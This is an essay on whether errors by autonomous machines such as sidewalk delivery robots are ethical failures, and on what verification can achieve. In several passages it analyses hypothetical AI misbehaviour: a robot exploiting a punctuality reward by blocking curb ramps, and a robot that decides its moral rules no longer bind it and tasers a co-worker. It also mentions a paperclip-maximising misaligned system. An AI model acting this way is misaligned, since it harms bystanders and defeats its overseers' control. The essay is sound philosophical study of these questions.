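# Are Errors in Autonomous Machines Ethical Failures, and Can Verification Bring Them to Zero?

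## What counts as an error in an autonomous machine?

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task, without a person deciding each step. A driverless taxi chooses its lane and speed, a delivery robot chooses its path along the sidewalk, and a software agent booking a trip chooses which sites to open and what to buy. All of them sometimes do the wrong thing. Engineers have mostly treated this as a reliability problem, which they work on with testing, mathematical proof and backup components. Some writers on robotics hold that these errors are also ethical failures, meaning conduct that is morally wrong whether or not anyone is to blame. Whether they are right and whether engineers could ever bring the number of errors to zero both depend on what counts as an error.

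The word "autonomous" has a wider and a narrower use. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) applies it to systems whose software makes decisions without human control. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly, classing a driverless underground train as merely automated because it runs through a fixed sequence of actions under rules that allow no deviation. A sidewalk robot with hand-written rules for waiting and crossing is autonomous in the wider sense, which fits ordinary speech better. It is also the simplest test case, because anyone with access to its code can read the rules.

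### Faults, errors and failures

An error, in the ordinary sense, is an output or action that differs from what the machine should have done according to a stated standard. Errors usually result from a fault, which is a defect in design, code, training or hardware that can produce them. A machine can have a fault for years without making an error if nothing triggers it. A critical failure is an error so serious that the developers' safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, rules it out altogether. For a delivery robot, knocking over a pedestrian would presumably be a critical failure, but delivering cold food would not.

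Dependability engineers, who study how far people can justifiably rely on computer systems, use "error" more narrowly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) reserves the word for a wrong internal state. A fault that becomes active causes an error. If the error spreads to the service the system delivers and makes it deviate from what it should be, that event is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because a redundant component compensates or the program overwrites the bad value before using it. So an engineer who promises "error tolerance" is promising that wrong internal states will not turn into wrong actions. People who call machine errors unethical mean the wrong actions, which engineers call failures, and "error" has that ordinary meaning from here on.

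An incident in Pittsburgh fits the engineers' chain of fault, error and failure. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a Starship Technologies delivery robot stopped in the curb cut, the ramp that joins the street to the sidewalk. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, as she recounts in an essay excerpted by the disability-journalism centre NCDJ. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, a Starship spokesman said that the robots should wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that intersection. On this account, the bad map entry was the fault, which lay dormant until a robot came to that corner. The robot then computed the wrong waiting position, which was the error in the narrow sense, and the blocked ramp was the failure.

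### Can a program malfunction at all?

Turing (1950) attributed the claim that machines cannot make mistakes to a confusion between two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently than its designers planned. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and so cannot have them. An error of conclusion can happen only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types out a false equation has made an error of conclusion even if every part of it works perfectly.

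*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) begins by distinguishing two ways ordinary artefacts can malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor with missing teeth. It misfunctions when it does its job but also produces a harmful side effect that it need not produce, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats in the hand. On this definition, a petrol car's pollution is not a misfunction as long as no comparable car avoids polluting.

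Both tests compare one item with normal items of its type, which does not work for copies of a program. Every copy contains the same instructions, so none can do worse than the others unless the hardware it runs on fails. Suppose a programmer means to multiply x by y but types x + y. Given 3 and 4, the program returns 7 instead of 12. Given 2 and 2, it returns 4, so a test with only those inputs would miss the mistake. Floridi and colleagues argue that, strictly, the program adds correctly and the mistake is the programmer's. They treat a real case from 2008 the same way. A patch for the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as one that the operating system needs to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the patch behaved alike, so none was a broken copy of a sound original. A whole software product can still misfunction in a limited sense,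 by comparison with other products. For example, a word processor might restart whenever someone switches to a right-to-left script and indents the text, while a rival product handles the same steps without trouble. Floridi and colleagues attribute even this to an error in design or specification.

The argument matters for blame because it traces every software failure to a designer. de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that it assumes that a program is a self-contained unit and that the program gives the engineer complete control over what the machine does. They reject both assumptions. They argue that software has grown too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that so many people help make and run it that its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. On the site Understanding Software (2025),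 they add that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it. Floridi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They treat a faulty compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, as more software with a design error of its own. On this view the original program still hasn't malfunctioned, but the conclusion about responsibility gains little support, because the failure may come from many small decisions by strangers rather than one designer's mistake. Both sides accept that 7 is the wrong answer to 3 times 4, but they disagree about where the fault lies.

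### One robot, four standards

The 7 is the correct output of the code, but it isn't what the programmer intended. Engineers constantly face this mismatch, and Avižienis and colleagues resolve it by judging failure against what people intend a system to do, not against the written specification. If a service meets its specification and people still cannot accept it, the specification was faulty, and they may discover this only after the damage is done. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

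A variation on the Pittsburgh incident shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose the map is correct, and the programmers wrote a rule that the robot must wait for the signal at the lowest point of the curb and stay still while any person is close. The robot rolls into the ramp and stops. A wheelchair user approaches from the road, and because she is close, the robot stays put. This could plausibly happen. In NYRA's *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems*, a delivery-robot company's representative explains that the machines yield to pedestrians by stopping, go on if the person steps aside, and otherwise "sit there forever".

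Against the code's specification, this robot has made no error. It did everything on the list.

If the standard is the designers' intention, the answer depends on what they had considered. If they wanted a robot that never obstructs anyone and forgot about ramps, the robot erred and the fault is in the rule. If they noticed the ramps and decided the clash would be rare enough to accept, the robot did what they intended. Avižienis and colleagues classify such decisions as deliberate faults without malice, which generally come from trade-offs over performance, convenience or cost. Often nobody recognises them as faults until the system has behaved unacceptably.

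Defining error by the user's need gives a stranger result. The user is the customer, whose dinner arrives, so the robot made no error. The woman in the road ordered nothing, so her needs don't count. In *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk*, Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues (2021) drew on 24 interviews with officials, disabled residents, activists, operators and developers to describe how delivery robots and rental scooters obstruct people who never chose to deal with them. They urge designers to take these non-users into account. If everyone who shares the sidewalk counts as a user, the woman's needs count too, and the robot failed badly.

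The remaining standard is morality. A machine that keeps a person in traffic endangers her and blocks an entrance meant for her. That is bad whatever the specification required, but it does not follow that any person, let alone the robot, did wrong.

Disputes about errors are often disputes about which of these standards applies. After the real incident, The Spoon's *Starship’s Robots Pulled From University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident* reports, Starship said its footage confirmed that Ackerman had been able to get onto the sidewalk. Ackerman says she got up in a panic by climbing the curb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and can leave her stuck halfway. Both accounts can be true, because Starship's concerns whether she reached the sidewalk at all, while hers concerns whether she could use the ramp. Footage alone cannot settle such a question. A runner's video showed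 several robots from the company Coco blocking a sidewalk in September 2026, as ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports, but the video could look exactly the same whether the cause was a bad map or a badly chosen rule.

### When no line of code states the behaviour

In the altered ramp case, somebody had at least written a rule. Luckcuck distinguishes symbolic systems, which work from explicit statements and rules, from sub-symbolic ones such as neural networks, which extract patterns from large amounts of data and are much harder to inspect. Suppose a robot has learned from photographs what a curb ramp looks like, and it fails to recognise one under snow. It has broken no rule about snowy ramps, since there is none, and the code that runs the network has executed perfectly, so this is purely an error of conclusion. Turing's serious example was a machine that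 draws conclusions by scientific induction, from past cases to new ones, and he wrote that we must expect such a method to go wrong occasionally. The fault is also hard to locate, since the photographs may have included too few snowy streets, or no single omission may explain the miss.

Reinforcement learning weakens the link to a written standard in a different way. The system tries out actions and settles on the policy that maximises a numerical signal, which van Lier and colleagues call a proxy for the task. If a delivery robot's signal rewards punctuality and penalises collisions, the robot might score very well by waiting in the ramp when that saves two seconds. It would then satisfy the only specification it has. Van Lier and colleagues focus mainly on robots that go on learning after release, some of which set their own sub-goals and develop abilities that nobody anticipated. Even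 the designers' intentions are a weak standard for those robots, because the designers never formed an intention about most of what the robots come to do. Their behaviour can still be judged against the needs of the people around them and against morality.

Engineers can write partial standards for learned components. For example, two inputs that look identical to a person should receive the same classification, which Luckcuck describes as a key property for neural networks. A team can check this without defining a ramp, but a network that passes could still consistently miss every snow-covered ramp in the city.

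### Verification and validation

A specification is the written statement of what a machine must and must not do. Verification shows that the machine meets the specification, and validation shows that the specification is right for the machine's real use. Luckcuck cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which the question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?"

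The robot with the bad waiting rule would pass verification every time. A year of testing, or a formal mathematical proof that a model of the robot obeys the rule in every case covered, would only make its makers more certain that it will wait in ramps. Verification is still very useful. Luckcuck reports a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found when a robot ran in the field. But people had already recognised those 33 as bugs. Testers would not have discovered the ramp problem by simulating a street with no wheelchair users, but they probably would have in an afternoon's trial with a few of them. Anat Caspi, who directs a centre for accessible technology at the University of Washington, told FreightWaves that the field is good at avoiding collisions but poor at making robots fit in around people, and that evaluation has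 to include how well they fit in.

Validation checks a machine against people's needs, which somebody has to judge without a reference document. Avižienis and colleagues expect specifications, like any system, to contain faults. A team can therefore reach zero errors against its specification without knowing how many remain by the other standards.

### Four readings of the claim that errors are unethical

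In a passage on BS 8611, a British standard for the ethical design of robots, Luckcuck comes close to claiming that errors as such are unethical. The standard defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and Luckcuck writes that leaving such harms for the operation phase "is, by definition, unethical". This criticizes the people who leave harms until later, and it covers only errors that do ethical harm. "By definition" is also too hasty, because if van Lier and colleagues are right that some effects of learning robots become visible only after release, every such robot would be unethical, however careful its makers. The broader claim about errors as such can be read in at least four ways.

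One reading is that the machine itself does wrong, so the robot in the ramp is at fault much as a person who refused to move would be. People sometimes see robots that way. In Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the man says that the robot's movement "just seemed really intentional". But to be at fault, the robot would have to be a moral agent, something that moral standards can bind, and appearing to act with intent is not enough to make it one.

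One view is that the makers do wrong, because the programmers failed to consider ramps or because the company tolerated the clash. On this view, an error that no reasonable care would have prevented, such as the sudden failure of a well-maintained sensor, is not an ethical failure.

Deploying a fallible machine is wrong. This can hold even if everyone took every care, because the machine will still err sometimes and the people it endangers did not agree to the risk. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a robot's conduct cannot completely match human values, in theory or in practice. Some risk of harm will therefore always remain after all safety measures, and they ask when this residual risk is acceptable. If no residual risk were acceptable, nobody could release such a machine.

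The claim that engineers should handle errors as ethical failures is advice about practice. A team that follows it looks for ethical hazards at the design stage, as BS 8611 recommends, and investigates a blocked ramp as seriously as a collision. It might also fit the robot with what Luckcuck calls an ethical black box, which records sensor input and internal state so that investigators can reconstruct a decision afterwards. The advice could be sound even if no robot can do wrong and nobody was negligent, provided that teams that follow it hurt fewer people.

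## Can a machine do wrong by making a mistake?

A delivery robot stuck in a curb ramp has no intentions towards anyone, so it looks like a simple confusion to say that the robot itself does wrong. The best argument for saying so leaves intentions out of morality altogether. It comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, who published it ten years before Floridi and others argued that programs cannot malfunction. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose that an agent can be morally good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". For errors, the argument needs four premises:

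- An autonomous machine is an agent.
- Whether an agent's action is good or evil depends on what the action observably does, not on what the agent intends.
- Some of a machine's errors do serious harm.
- A single evil action is enough to make the agent evil.

It follows that a machine that makes one seriously harmful error is evil, even though it has no mind. Nobody disputes that some errors do serious harm, so the argument depends on the other premises.

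### Is the machine an agent?

Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, can also change its state without one, and can change the rules by which its state changes. A sidewalk robot stops when a person comes near and sets off again when a timer runs out, so it meets the first two conditions. If programmers wrote its rules by hand, it fails the third because it never changes them.

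But Floridi and Sanders make agency depend on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer chooses to describe. A pedestrian who sees the robot wait in one place today and another tomorrow might conclude that its rules have changed. An engineer who reads the code sees one fixed rule applied to a new map. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* turns this into an objection, using the example of a machine that runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify. At the designer's level of abstraction, this machine is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also criticizes the three conditions and the wider attempt to derive moral agency from computing concepts such as state transitions.

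The objection seems right for robots with fixed rules, because whether something did wrong should not depend on whether the onlooker has read the code. It is weaker against the robots that van Lier and colleagues discuss, which keep learning after release, because their designers, like any pedestrian, can see the rules change.

### One violation is enough

Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on observables, the measurable features that appear at the chosen level. For a delivery robot, one observable might be the width of sidewalk it leaves free, and somebody might set the threshold at 90 centimetres. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it, so a robot that leaves less than 90 centimetres even once counts as evil.

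No number of good actions makes up for a bad one, so this is a zero-error standard, at least for errors that cross the threshold. Suppose a robot makes one decision per second, and each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. The chance that the robot is still good after n decisions is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is 37% after a million decisions (less than twelve days) and under 1% after two months. Most adults would also fail this standard, because they have harmed someone at least once.

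How strict the standard is depends on which observable and threshold people choose. If the threshold covers only sidewalk width, a robot could deliver cold dinners every night and still count as good. If the observable is the robot's record over a year and the threshold is five blocked ramps, a robot that blocked four would also count as good. Choosing the right observable and threshold takes an ordinary moral judgment, which measurement cannot replace, and most of the disagreement about a real robot would be about that judgment.

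An earlier paper used a more lenient standard for agents. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, call an agent evil overall only if the "preponderance" of its actions or intentions is evil. They concede that this standard is awkward to apply because an agent's possible actions are probably infinite. Applying it requires choosing a period of time or predicting what the agent will do next. Still, a robot that blocks a ramp once in ten thousand trips would fall far short of a preponderance.

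For single operations inside a computer system, however, the 2001 paper is stricter than the later one. People first rank the possible states of the system from better to worse. An operation is then good if no transition it can make leads to a worse state, and evil if at least one does. Floridi and Sanders say that this can be settled by proof or counterexample. A fault that allows one bad transition would therefore make an operation evil, even if nobody ever triggered it.

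### Evil without an evildoer

The second premise, that intentions don't matter, gets its main support from the 2001 paper. Floridi and Sanders describe a computerised monitor that restarts during an operation because its software clashes with other running programs. The patient is at greater risk until the monitor is working again. They define an evil action as one that severely and unnecessarily damages, or can damage, whoever it affects, and the restart fits this definition. Philosophers have traditionally sorted evils into moral evil, which responsible agents produce, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods. Since the restart seems to be neither, Floridi and Sanders add a category of artificial evil.

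Floridi and Sanders consider the objection that artificial evil is just the moral evil of the people who made the machine. They accept it for artificial things that do not govern themselves, such as traffic and pollution. For things that do, such as robots and software agents, they compare the makers to parents, who may share some blame for what a child does but are not normally responsible for what a grown son does wrong. In 2001 they thought that only software could raise the problem, because people could trace physical machines to their origins and robots that adapted their own behaviour were science fiction. Robots that learn now exist, so the problem is no longer limited to software. How much blame the makers bear is a question about human liability, and answering it does not settle whether the machine did wrong.

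Floridi and Sanders also disagree with the philosopher John Kekes, who holds that every evil action counts against the agent who did it and makes that agent responsible. Many people do evil without choosing it freely or understanding it, so Kekes has to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Floridi and Sanders would rather keep the principle and accept that some evil actions have a source but no responsible agent. Their example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were.

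*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* makes a general separation between morality and responsibility. A machine can be accountable for an evil, meaning that it is the source of that evil, without being responsible, which would mean that it deserves blame. Engineers could then identify which robot needs repair without asking what it intended.

This shows that a machine can be the source of something morally bad, but not that it did wrong. Floridi and Sanders's own scheme treats a flood as a source of natural evil, and nobody thinks floods do wrong. Governing itself is not enough to make a robot a wrongdoer either, since animals govern themselves and Floridi and Sanders still count harm by an animal as natural evil if nobody can hold the animal responsible. To show that the machine did wrong, the argument needs a further premise, that the machine had a duty and broke it. Floridi and Sanders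 might answer that talk of duties comes from a tradition preoccupied with agents, while the victim cares about the damage. The woman in the road may well agree, but the damage alone cannot establish that the robot did wrong.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor offers a finer classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in camel races in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to avoid bad outcomes, such as an autopilot with safety limits. An explicit ethical agent represents moral categories and uses them to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents positions and works out moves. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, intentions and free will,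 as an ordinary adult does.

Moor also describes an ethical impact agent that becomes an unethical impact agent without any change to its code. He calls it the Goodman agent, after Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who invented the colour "grue" to make a puzzle about predictions that hold only up to a certain date. The agent contains a date bug like those that worried people before the year 2000. It does useful work until the date rolls over, and then its output harms people.

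Under the 2004 definition, this machine becomes evil when it first produces a harmful output. Under the 2001 account of operations, it was evil all along because the bad transition was always possible. Moor's label, "unethical impact agent", means that the machine's effects are now bad and doesn't imply either view. The fault that explains those effects is the way a programmer stored dates. A sidewalk robot with hand-written rules is an impact agent and perhaps an implicit ethical agent. Its errors have moral effects, but Moor's scheme doesn't make them wrongs that the robot commits.

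Brey (2014) goes further and doesn't call artifacts "agents" at all. He uses "moral factor" for any part of a social or technical network that has moral implications. The robot in the ramp is a moral factor, and so are the ramp's width and the length of the green light. This keeps what Floridi and Sanders rightly say about effects without suggesting that the robot owed anybody anything.

### Does wrongdoing need reasons?

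*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) begins with an example in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did wrong depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler then distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong, which she calls deontic moral agents, from agents whom others can properly hold responsible. Like Floridi and Sanders, she allows that an agent could do wrong without being responsible for it. She also argues that moral agency does not require consciousness.

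She nevertheless concludes that existing AI systems are neither kind of agent. They lack mental states, so they cannot act intentionally, and they also lack moral understanding and cannot respond to moral reasons. Responding to a moral reason means, roughly, recognising that something counts for or against an action and acting differently because of it. The woman in the road is a reason for the robot to move. A person in its place would see that without any rule about ramps, but the robot moves only if its code or training happens to make it move in that situation.

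Semler was judging the language models and reinforcement learning systems of January 2025. Her finding that such systems have only minimal moral competence could soon be outdated as they improve. Her argument that they have no mental states is more durable because better scores would not refute it, but philosophers dispute it more.

*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* uses a different criterion. It ties moral agency to accountability, meaning that others can sensibly praise or censure the agent. It argues that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel states like pride and shame, which excludes any machine without consciousness, however sophisticated. But this argument concerns praise and blame, and someone who separates wrongness from blame can accept all of it and still ask whether the machine did wrong.

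*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built to optimise a score cannot respond to norms. Such a system treats a limit that should be absolute as one more factor to trade off against others. A medical system, for example, might recommend a dangerous treatment because the patient wants it. On this account, such errors are predictable results of the design, and the machine cannot break a rule in the sense needed for wrongdoing because it never treated anything as a rule. The conclusion is probably too strong for a machine as a whole, since engineers can put a fixed limit around its optimiser and block any action that breaks it. But a machine constrained in this way has still not recognised a duty.

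Companies are a harder case for the view that only minds can do wrong. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, notes that people generally hold companies morally responsible though they are not human, and asks whether machines could qualify in the same way. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* also cites organizations as moral agents. But the comparison only weakly supports the idea that the robot can do wrong, because a company has members who can understand a complaint and change its policy in response, and the robot has no such members. If the people who run the robot count as part of the agent, the agent that did wrong is the company.

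### Technical failures and ethical decisions

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) defines an ethical violation as a decision that knowingly breaks a moral norm, and a safety violation as a failure to meet a technical requirement. He complains that many articles on AI ethics present safety violations as ethical problems. He discusses a Tesla driver who died after the car's Autopilot failed to recognise a truck. Autopilot did not decide to risk the driver's life, because it had not registered the truck. The crash still raises ethical questions about the people who designed, sold and supervised the system.

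He puts the difference in symbols. A knowing violation by agent x, doing action a, has the form

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)),

which means that x does a while its stored knowledge includes that a is not allowed. If x does something forbidden but its stored knowledge does not include the prohibition, the form is does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬may(x, a)). "Knows" here means only that the machine's knowledge base contains the statement, which may even be false.

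Sifakis applies the same reasoning to safeguards that physically prevent a machine from carrying out a forbidden action. If the safeguard breaks and the machine carries out the action, that is a technical failure and "not necessarily an ethical decision by the agent". A robot whose collision brake fails has not decided to hit anyone. The word "necessarily" leaves room for a case in which a machine represents a rule, gives something else priority, and breaks the rule while the safeguard is down. A sidewalk robot might store the rule that it must never wait in a ramp and still wait there because its settings rank punctuality higher. That would fit the formula for a knowing violation, but it would not be a mistake. If wrongdoing takes knowledge, an honest mistake about the facts cannot be wrongdoing, and the cases closest to machine wrongdoing are those in which the machine did what it had chosen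 to do.

Sifakis does not think that even such a robot would be morally responsible. People who break norms can lose their reputation, freedom and quality of life, and switching off a machine is not the same as punishing it. He also considers the process scheduler, the part of an operating system that divides processor time between programs. If every unfair output were an ethical failure, a scheduler that kept one program waiting would be unethical, which he calls absurd.

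Floridi and Sanders can reply to part of this. Sifakis's definition makes knowledge a condition of ethical violation from the start, and Oedipus is supposed to show that someone can do a terrible deed without knowing it. They can also say that the scheduler does no severe damage, though this is a little awkward because they argue that programs and data can themselves suffer artificial evil. Even so, people decide what counts as a worse state of a computer system, and few would consider a slow program as bad as a driver's death. Floridi and Sanders cannot easily answer the Tesla case. They can correctly call the crash an evil that came from the car, but this tells us nothing more about the car than that Autopilot failed to recognise the truck.

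van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object to the vocabulary itself. They are writing against researchers who want to give robots moral reasoning so that robots will not hurt people. Lawn mowers and elevator doors can hurt people too, and engineers deal with that by adding a guard or a sensor. Nobody tries to make a moral lawn mower. If preventing harm is all that "moral" means, they argue, "safe" is the right word, and "moral" suggests a machine that cares about its users. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could injure a frail resident, so handlers train it to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but the human operator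 makes the decision.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Floridi and Sanders, who never say that machines reason morally. But the dog is a direct counterexample to their view. They hold that animals can be moral agents without free will or mental states, and if the therapy dog knocks a resident over, it is evil by their threshold. It seems more natural to say that something bad happened and that the handler should find out why.

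### Could a truly autonomous machine do wrong at all?

Hooker and Kim turn the whole question around. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, use "autonomous" in a sense that goes back to Immanuel Kant. Being free of human control is not enough for it. A machine is autonomous in this sense only if it acts on reasons, and they argue that such a machine cannot act unethically. Their argument has these steps:

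1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

A mosquito's bite has a biological cause, but we can't reasonably say that the mosquito deliberated, so biting is behaviour rather than action. A hiccup is also behaviour, but holding your breath to stop the hiccups is an action, because you do it for a reason.

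Step 3 relies on the idea that a reason that justifies an action for one person justifies it for anyone in the same position. Suppose someone lies whenever it is convenient. If everyone lied for that reason, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop being convenient. Because the policy would defeat its own purpose, Hooker and Kim conclude that the reason is incoherent and cannot explain the lie. Lying to the police to protect Anne Frank's family passes the same test. The lie would still keep their hiding place secret if everyone lied for this reason and the police believed none of it.

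In this theory, a mistake is never wrongdoing. If an autonomous robot pulls you back from the curb because it rationally but wrongly believes that a car is coming, it has broken no principle, since the relevant one forbids plans that an agent is rationally bound to believe will interfere with someone else's. When the error comes directly from a neural network, Hooker and Kim treat the network's output as a cause of the robot's behaviour and not a reason for it, so the mistake, like a hiccup, is not something the robot does for a reason.

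The weak point is step 3, because explaining an action is different from justifying it. If a thief takes a watch because he wants it, his desire explains the theft. His reason may fail the test of everyone acting on it, which would show that the theft was unjustified, but we still understand why he took the watch and still count the theft as his action. If Hooker and Kim were right, no human being would ever have acted unethically, because burglars and fraudsters would only have exhibited behaviour. They accept this consequence, but it counts heavily against their argument.

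It also makes the good news about machines less useful. In an earlier version that he wrote alone under the same title, Hooker (2018) grants that any ethical theory we program will have bugs, to be found and removed like other bugs, and that some attempts at building autonomous machines will produce "clever scoundrels". By his definition, these machines are not autonomous when they misbehave. This does little to reassure people who live with such a machine, because they need to know beforehand which kind it is.

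Two years before Hooker and Kim, Podschwadek (2017) argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*. He imagines MU14, a maintenance robot at a military facility. When a crate blocks a doorway, MU14 checks that moving it is permissible and then moves it. Later a co-worker, Frank, blocks the way and refuses to move. MU14 has a built-in taser and believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway but would be morally wrong. It also believes that this moral verdict should guide what it does, which Podschwadek calls normative endorsement. Without that belief, he argues, a robot that spares Frank is only following its wiring or avoiding a penalty, and deserves no praise. He compares such a robot to a sharp knife, which we can call good without praising it.

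An agent that can endorse a moral rule can also stop endorsing it. MU14 might notice that its moral rules are incomplete and conflict with each other, and decide that they no longer bind it. Podschwadek concludes that full moral autonomy includes the option of deliberately acting immorally. This view fits ordinary ideas about people much better than Hooker and Kim's theory does. We praise someone for telling a truth that harms their own interests partly because they could have lied.

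His example also shows the difference between a mistake and a wrong. Suppose MU14 mistakes Frank for a crate and shoves him aside. That is an error, and it may hurt him. Now suppose MU14 recognises Frank, knows the rule against tasering him, decides that the rule doesn't matter, and fires. Only the second case looks like wrongdoing by the robot, even though it identified Frank correctly. Podschwadek leaves open whether anyone could build an MU14, and he classes self-driving cars with machines that merely carry information.

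### Errors and wrongs in a two-by-two table

Most of the errors discussed so far have been harmful. It is easier to test whether errors are unethical in themselves if we separate whether the machine departed from its specification from whether its behavior harmed someone. The two often go together, but the sidewalk robot can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Nobody is harmed | Somebody is harmed |
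|---|---|---|
| **The robot departs from its specification** | It stops half a metre from its waiting point on an empty street. | A bad map entry makes it wait in a ramp while a wheelchair user is in the road. |
| **The robot meets its specification** | It waits behind the ramp and lets people pass. | It obeys a badly chosen waiting rule and stays in the ramp while she is in the road. |

The robot that stops half a metre off on an empty street has made an error, but it would be odd to call this an ethical failure, so an error need not be a wrong. The robot that obeys a bad rule has made no error against its specification, but it leaves a person in traffic just as the robot with the bad map does. If the robot with the bad map does wrong, it is hard to see why the robot with the bad rule doesn't.

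Hooker and Kim give another example of a machine that executes its instructions flawlessly. A self-driving ambulance's software contains thousands of narrow instructions to use the siren for non-emergency trips, each for one route at one time of day. No single instruction would make other drivers ignore sirens, but together they amount to a general policy of using the siren to save time, and if every ambulance followed that policy, drivers would stop giving way. The ambulance can therefore follow every instruction perfectly and still be part of something wrong. The designer hid that wrong, perhaps without noticing, by dividing the policy into small pieces.

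A defender of the claim could measure error by a moral standard instead of by the specification. The robot with the bad waiting rule would then have erred, and every moral error would be a moral failure. But this makes the claim true by definition, so an engineer learns nothing new from it. By any other standard, "error" and "wrong" refer to different events. The threshold view doesn't make them match either, because it classifies cases by whether someone is harmed. On that view, the two robots that leave someone in the road do evil, and the one that stops in the wrong place on an empty street does not. So even if Floridi and Sanders are right, the evil comes from the harm.

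### Wrong without blame

An action can be wrong without anyone being to blame for it, so showing that nobody could blame the robot would not show that it did nothing wrong. Suppose a nurse injects a drug that the manufacturer has mislabelled, and the patient dies. Many philosophers would say that she did the wrong thing, because she gave a patient a lethal injection, but that she is blameless, because she had no way of knowing. Her ignorance would not excuse her if the label had looked odd and she had not checked.

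Sifakis similarly warns that his formula for unknowing violations describes what the machine has stored and doesn't rule out responsibility for what is missing. The machine may have failed to acquire the knowledge, or its designers or operators may have left its knowledge base out of date. We can ask whether a robot should have known, as we do with the nurse, but this soon becomes a question of whether somebody should have given it the information.

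The nurse and the robot also escape blame for different reasons. The nurse can be blamed for what she does, but this time she has an excuse. A robot that cannot respond to moral reasons is exempt from blame, as a falling branch is, and needs no excuse. The nurse's act can be wrong because she has duties to her patient and can understand them. Without those duties and that understanding, the robot's act is a harmful event and not a wrong. It is therefore a mistake to argue, as people sometimes do, that the robot must have done wrong blamelessly, like the nurse, because the harm was real and nobody could blame the robot.

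Luck makes the problem harder. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams used the term "moral luck" for our habit of judging people partly by things they do not control. Two drivers are equally careless about their brakes, and a child runs out in front of only one of them. We judge that driver more harshly, although the two behaved identically until then. Some philosophers think the unlucky driver really has done something worse, while others think both deserve the same blame and we are just reacting to the outcome.

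Suppose a company sends out a thousand robots with the same software and the same map error at one street corner, and only one robot reaches that corner while a wheelchair user is in the road. Under the threshold in Floridi and Sanders's 2004 paper, that robot is now evil and the other 999 are still good, though any of them would have done the same thing in its place. Any moral judgment here should apply to something all thousand robots share, such as the map, the program, or the decision to send them out.

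## When an AI agent causes harm, was it a mistake or a bad aim?

An engineer could fix all thousand robots with the bad map by correcting one entry. That wouldn't fix a robot that waits in ramps because its training rewarded punctuality, since a better map would only show it more ramps where waiting saves two seconds. AI researchers distinguish a robot that fails at the right goal because its map is wrong from one that can fully achieve the wrong goal because its reward signal was bad.

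In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines an aligned AI system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. A system that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned system can also misunderstand instructions, overlook side effects and even make moral errors. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property "intent alignment". His stereotypical example of a system that lacks it is one that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while people want humanity to flourish.

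Christiano kept the definition narrow partly because he expected the other problems to need totally different techniques. Knowledge and ability make an aligned assistant more useful but not more aligned. They can make a misaligned system more harmful, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The remedy for a mistake is therefore information, skill or a chance to ask. Dealing with a bad aim takes different training, or restrictions that stop the system from acting on it.

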